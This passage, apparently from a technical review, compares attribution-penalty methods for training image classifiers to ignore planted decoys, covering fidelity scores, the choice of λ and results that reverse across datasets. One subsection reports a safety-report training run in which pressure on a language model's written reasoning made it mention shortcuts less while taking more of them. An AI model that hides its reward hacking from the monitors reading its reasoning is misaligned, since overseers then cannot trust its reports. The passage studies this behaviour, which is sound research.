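Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful by replacing pixels with a neutral value, 5% of the image at a time. They did this once starting with the most important pixels according to the map, and once starting with the least important. If the map is faithful, the network's prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second.

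Let Mᵢ be 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps that start with the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. Let Lᵢ be the same for steps that start with the least important ones. With n steps in total, the fidelity score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

The cubed factor gives early steps much more weight. With 20 steps, the factor is 1 for the first step, 0.86 for the second and 0.17 for the tenth. The highest possible score is about 5.5.

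In the most revealing case, the researchers used all four objectives, a combination based on VisFIS, to train a ResNet-18 on images where a patch matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the randomized test set rose. The network did better on clothing-only images and worse on patch-only images, and its maps concentrated more on the clothing. But the fidelity score fell for the attribution methods they tested.

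Training seems to have shifted the maps toward the clothing more than it shifted the network itself. The network still responded somewhat to the patch, but the new maps showed too little of this response. Before training, the maps highlighted the patch. The patch is an implausible reason for recognizing clothing, but those maps were accurate because the network relied on it.

The fidelity score could also fall without any map becoming less faithful, because the corrected network may depend on evidence that takes longer to remove. Suppose a network uses only the patch, its map marks the patch, and the patch covers less than 5% of the image. The first step removes the patch and changes the prediction, so the score is close to 5.5. Suppose the corrected network uses only the clothing, and its map marks exactly the clothing. Clothing covers more pixels, so the prediction might not change until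 the third step. The first two steps would then subtract 1 + 0.86 points and leave a score of about 3.7, even though both maps are correct.

The fidelity score can fall even when training doesn't use attributions. With background decoys that matched the label in 95% of training images, sufficiency raised accuracy and shifted the network toward the clothing, but the fidelity score fell for all six attribution methods. Sufficiency has no attribution in its loss, so training didn't directly reward maps that looked better than the network's behavior. The drop must have come from the changed network and how the attribution methods or the fidelity score responded to it. A similar drop in the patch case is therefore weak evidence that the attribution penalties made the maps misleading.

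Swapping the patch's color on otherwise unchanged images would help show whether the corrected network still uses the patch. If its predictions often followed the new color while its maps gave the patch little importance, the maps would have become misleading. If its logits barely changed, the low attribution on the patch would be correct and the fidelity score would be an unreliable measure.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe fidelity as a test of how the network reacts to one particular way of altering images, not as proof that it uses the right features. They found no objective that improved fidelity consistently. The overall conclusions were the same for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, although it started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

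Their decoys were artificial, and they used only plain input gradients as the attribution during training. They also set the weights of the combined objective one at a time instead of tuning them together, so the objective may be capable of more than they observed. They propose next training networks to produce deliberately uninformative or implausible maps. If such a network behaved like an uncorrected one, that would show directly how much a map can change while the behavior it is supposed to explain stays the same.

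### Training pressure on written reasoning

A similar separation occurred in a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. The results, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, concern shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good grade without doing the task as intended.

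The model's references to shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. References stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to a released model.

An attribution penalty makes this kind of omission harder. A language model can take a shortcut without writing about it, but an input gradient is determined by the function the network computes. The network cannot lower the gradient at a training image without changing that function near the image. But it can still respond to larger changes in the decoy, as in the staircase example.

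## Ranking attribution methods by how well their penalties work

When a penalty fails to remove a decoy, researchers also count this against the attribution method. Rieger and colleagues concluded from the results on ColorMNIST that contextual decomposition was the only method that "captures and removes color bias". In *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), Shao, Skryagin and colleagues gave a reason to expect such failures when they warned that training may not converge if the penalty uses an unfaithful attribution.

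A failure is strong evidence against an attribution only if nothing else could have caused it, and published comparisons point to several other causes.

### Four more penalties

Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares an image x with other training images x′. The score of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′),

over random choices of x′ and of α between 0 and 1. On Decoy MNIST, x′ usually has a black corner where x has its swatch, so the average covers large changes in shade that the gradient at x misses. Training has to estimate this average from a few random samples, which makes the penalty noisy.

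The Grad-CAM penalty rescales the heat map, then adds up its squared values inside the mask. Because of the rescaling, a network can lower the penalty by raising the map's values outside the mask.

An influence function estimates how a small change to a training example would affect the trained network's loss on a test example. The full formula requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. Shao and colleagues replace this inverse with the identity matrix and drop the test example, since training has no access to it. This leaves ∇ₓ∇_θL, which describes how changing each pixel would change the update to the network's parameters θ. They sum this over the parameters, multiply it by the input gradient at the same pixel, and square the product.

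The influence-function penalty therefore contains the input gradient as a factor. If the input gradient at the swatch is zero, so is this penalty, and the staircase network satisfies both penalties. Comparing the two penalties therefore does not compare two independent attribution methods.

In 2024, Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalized activations instead. At several depths in a convolutional network, they add up the activations of all channels to get one map A_l per layer. They widen the mask slightly, shrink it to the size of each map, and minimize

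(1/L) Σ_l ‖M_l ⊙ A_l‖₁,

where L is the number of layers and M_l is the resized mask. This requires no derivative with respect to the input. On ResNet-18, training ran at 36.7 steps per second, compared with 12.5 for the gradient penalty and 7.3 for influence functions.

An activation can be large even if later layers ignore it, and it does not depend on which class the network predicts, so it explains a prediction poorly. But if every activation that depends on the swatch is zero, no information about the swatch can reach the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that pushing these activations to zero also brings the input gradient to zero. They report better results from penalizing activations than from penalizing input gradients or influence functions. Ranking attribution methods by penalty performance would therefore put activations above input gradients, even though activations do not measure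 a feature's effect on the output.

### Reversals between datasets

The table brings together results from three comparisons. It gives test accuracy, or accuracy in the worst group where stated.

| Data | Source | No penalty | Input gradients | Contextual decomposition | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Rieger and colleagues | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% | Expected Gradients 97.8% |
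| ColorMNIST | Rieger and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% | Expected Gradients 10.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% | Grad-CAM 97.4%, influence functions 99.1% |
| Decoy FashionMNIST | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | 58.3% | 89.4% | 76.7% | Grad-CAM 78.6%, influence functions 87.6% |
| Skin lesions, no patches in test images | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | 88.4% | 88.1% | 87.9% | Grad-CAM 88.4%, influence functions 80.3% |
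| Decoy MNIST, half the image | Heo and colleagues | 15.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% | Integrated Gradients 26.7% |
| Leaves, worst group | Heo and colleagues | 54.8% | 68.2% | 54.2% | – |
| Skin lesions, worst group | Heo and colleagues | 55.9% | 60.2% | 60.9% | – |

Contextual decomposition outperformed the gradient penalty on ColorMNIST, scored almost 13 points lower on Decoy FashionMNIST, and had no effect on the half-image decoy. In the comparison that included influence functions, they had the highest accuracy on Decoy MNIST and the lowest on skin lesions, where their 80.3% is about what a classifier would score by calling every lesion benign.

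These reversals do not prove that any of the attributions is unfaithful. A method's penalty could succeed on one dataset and fail on another because the method describes one network well and the other badly. If so, no single dataset can support a general ranking of attribution methods.

The ranking was the same in the two most similar experiments. Rieger and colleagues and the *Typology* used almost the same convolutional network on Decoy MNIST. In both studies, the gradient penalty scored just under two points higher than the contextual decomposition penalty, although the scores without a penalty differed by 19 points between the studies.

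Rankings can also change when the attribution, dataset and network stay the same. On Decoy FashionMNIST, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports no gain from rewarding high Grad-CAM scores on the clothing when the masks were complete. When the masks marked only half of the relevant area, the same method gained 21 points and ranked second, behind the gradient penalty. Incomplete masks cannot have made Grad-CAM more faithful, so something other than low faithfulness must have caused the failure with complete masks.

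### How the 2023 study explains the conflict

Contextual decomposition did much worse in Heo and colleagues' experiments than in Rieger and colleagues' 2020 study, and Heo and colleagues discuss why in an appendix. On skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues used a large pre-trained network and measured how well it ranked the images. Heo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch, to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and measured accuracy in the worst group.

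They write that contextual decomposition did not beat the gradient penalty on skin lesions, but the two were effectively tied. The worst-group accuracies were 60.9% and 60.2%, with standard deviations across runs of 3.0 and 7.4 points.

They say the larger decoy caused the Decoy MNIST results. That explains why accuracy fell, but not why the gradient penalty still gained 57 points while contextual decomposition gained nothing.

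The strength of the penalty may partly explain the results. Heo and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1000 for both methods. The *Typology* used λ = 1,000,000 for contextual decomposition on the corner swatches, because the penalty was very small at λ = 1. However, Rieger and colleagues succeeded with values no higher than 10,000, so the necessary strength depends on the implementation. Repeating the half-image experiment with larger values would show whether the penalty was too weak. Uneven tuning of weight decay may also have contributed.

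### Two penalties on the same gradient

The sharpest reversal occurred on the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, where Viviano and colleagues compared two penalties on input gradients, GradMask and the 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues. GradMask raised ranking accuracy (AUC) from 0.70 to 0.74, while the 2017 penalty lowered it to 0.57.

Let z₀ and z₁ be the logits of the two classes, p₀ and p₁ their probabilities, and m a mask of the area outside the relevant region. The penalties on one image are

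GradMask: λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇|z₀ − z₁|‖

2017 penalty: λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇(log p₀ + log p₁)‖².

The two gradients are of different outputs, but with two classes they again differ only by a factor that is the same for every pixel. With z = z₀ − z₁, the first gradient is ∇z, up to sign, and the second is (1 − 2p₀)∇z. After rescaling, they give the same heat map, apart from its sign, unless the network is exactly undecided (p₀ = 1/2). Ranking attributions by how well their penalties work would therefore rate the same map both better and worse than no penalty.

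Unlike GradMask's penalty, the 2017 penalty includes the factor 1 − 2p₀, so it has little effect on uncertain predictions. It also squares the gradient's size, so its pressure weakens as the gradient shrinks, while GradMask's stays constant.

The tuned settings differed even more. The table includes the overlap between the mask of the relevant region and the input-gradient map. The last column shows a second experiment, which used λ = 1 for both penalties and validation images with the same misleading correlation as the training images.

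| Training | λ | Learning rate | Ranking accuracy | Overlap | Ranking accuracy, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.0100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| GradMask | 0.385 | 0.0092 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

For the 2017 penalty, the search chose the lowest λ it was allowed to try. GradMask pushes down G, the size of ∇z on the masked pixels, with a force of 0.385. The 2017 penalty pushes with a force of at most 0.0002·G, so the two forces would be equal only if G were at least 1,900. The 2017 penalty may therefore have had almost no influence on training, which would explain why the overlap hardly changed. If the penalty did not noticeably change the map, the experiment cannot test whether the map was right.

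A weak penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2017 penalty did little better with λ = 1. The learning rate in that experiment was still about a twelfth of GradMask's, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result either, because activation matching reached 0.71 in another test with a similarly low learning rate and a negligible λ of 10⁻¹⁶.

The search may have contributed. It scored each combination of settings on a single run, so a combination could be chosen because of one lucky run and then do worse on average over the ten final runs. To isolate the effect of the differentiated output, researchers would have to square both penalties or neither, use the same learning rate, and compare the penalties over a range of λ.

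Studies can differentiate different outputs and still call the result a "gradient penalty". Zhang and colleagues write the 2017 penalty as the gradient of the summed network outputs, without the logarithm. If those outputs were probabilities, their sum would always be 1, so its gradient, and therefore the penalty, would be zero for every network. The experiments presumably used logits or log probabilities, which give different penalties.

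### Failures during training

Some penalties fail because training becomes unstable. The influence-function penalty already contains a second derivative, so gradient descent needs a third. The *Typology* reports that the gradients grew out of control unless the researchers capped the penalty. Some runs crashed, particularly with influence functions, contextual decomposition and the Grad-CAM reward.

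The results also depended on when the penalty was introduced. When the researchers trained a network on the decoy for 50 epochs before switching on the penalty, the network recovered with every method except influence functions and contextual decomposition. Influence functions had given the highest accuracy on Decoy MNIST when the penalty was active from the start, and the researchers suspect that the method failed after the switch because of how it was tuned.

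Memory limits can also distort a comparison. On images of skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues could train with the gradient penalty only in batches of 16. They also had to lower the learning rate to 0.00001, a thousandth of their usual value, because higher rates produced invalid loss values. These limits kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

Small batches alone probably did not cause the gradient penalty's poor result. The *Typology* also used batches of 16 on skin lesions, with the same type of pre-trained network but a learning rate of 0.001. Its accuracy was 88.1% with the gradient penalty and 88.4% without it. Because most lesions are benign, accuracy could stay high even if the penalty did some harm. Training a network without a penalty at the 2020 study's low learning rate would show how much of the poor result came from the training conditions.

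Giving every method the same λ, or the same range of λ, is also an unfair comparison, because the scale of the loss can differ between methods and implementations. On Decoy MNIST, Shao and colleagues used λ = 10 for input gradients and λ = 0.001 for influence functions. The *Typology* also used 10 for input gradients, but 100,000 for influence functions, a hundred million times Shao and colleagues' value. Such differences can arise from the network or from details such as whether the code sums or averages over examples.

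### Choosing λ with decoy-free data

The main studies chose λ in very different ways.

| Study | Basis for the choice | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Penalty and cross-entropy of similar size | Usually 1000 |
| Shao and colleagues | Size of the two loss terms | 10 for gradients, 0.001 for influence functions on Decoy MNIST |
| Rieger and colleagues | Results on validation data | 0.1 to 10,000 |
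| *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | Accuracy on the randomized test set | 0.01 to 1,000,000 |
| Viviano and colleagues | Validation images with the misleading correlation reversed | 0.0001 to 10 |
| Heo and colleagues | Validation images whose decoy indicates a wrong digit (Decoy MNIST) | 1 to 1000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Validation loss with permuted decoys | 10⁻⁹ to 1 for gradients and activations, 1 to 10⁹ for influence functions |

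Only the choices in the first two rows can be made without data in which the decoy has been changed. Rieger and colleagues do not specify the decoys in their validation data, but the decoys were probably randomized, since a network can do well on images with the original decoy without a penalty.

Choosing λ on decoy-free data biases the test toward success, because the researchers train several networks and report the result for the one that ignores the decoy best. The penalty then has to work at only one of the strengths they tried, and it may work there through a side effect. For example, contextual decomposition with λ = 1,000,000 removed the swatch even though the mask was in the wrong place.

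Chance matters less. If nine values of λ had no real effect and the results varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the nine would still be about 1.5 points above average. That is far too little to explain a 20-point gain on Decoy MNIST, but enough to reorder methods that score between 97% and 99%.

Selection can even make a penalty look effective when its weight is practically zero. On the pneumonia X-rays, Viviano and colleagues repeated the hyperparameter search for activation matching with a wider range of λ. The search chose a value below 10⁻¹², and the network reached a ranking accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary network. They suspect that even very small values regularize the network strongly on this dataset. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's. With such slow training, selection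 on the reversed validation images could have favored a network that had not yet learned the shortcut.

A developer would have needed decoy-free data to identify the better methods. In the second enlarged-heart experiment, ranking accuracy on the validation images was 0.96 both without a penalty and with the 2017 penalty, and 0.98 with GradMask. Masked training had the lowest validation result, 0.93, but the highest test result, 0.78. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend using validation data from a different environment, and add that developers do not need to know exactly how the environments differ.

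The search ranges in the table also affect the ranking, because a method can rank low when its best setting lies outside the range. Zhang and colleagues tried the gradient penalty only up to λ = 1, and Viviano and colleagues only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues usually used 1000. The smaller maximums are not necessarily mistakes, since the networks and loss scales differ.

### Newer methods on the same benchmarks

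Researchers still use Decoy MNIST and planted patches as benchmarks. In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues tested their neighborhood penalties on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. They present the results as evidence that their training objective reduces reliance on the decoy better than earlier objectives.

Their experiment supports this claim but doesn't rank attribution methods, because the old penalty and all the new ones use the input gradient. On Decoy MNIST, the best new version beat the 2017 penalty by almost five points of average accuracy. That gap between penalties on the same attribution is larger than the two-point gap between penalties on four different attributions in the *Typology*.
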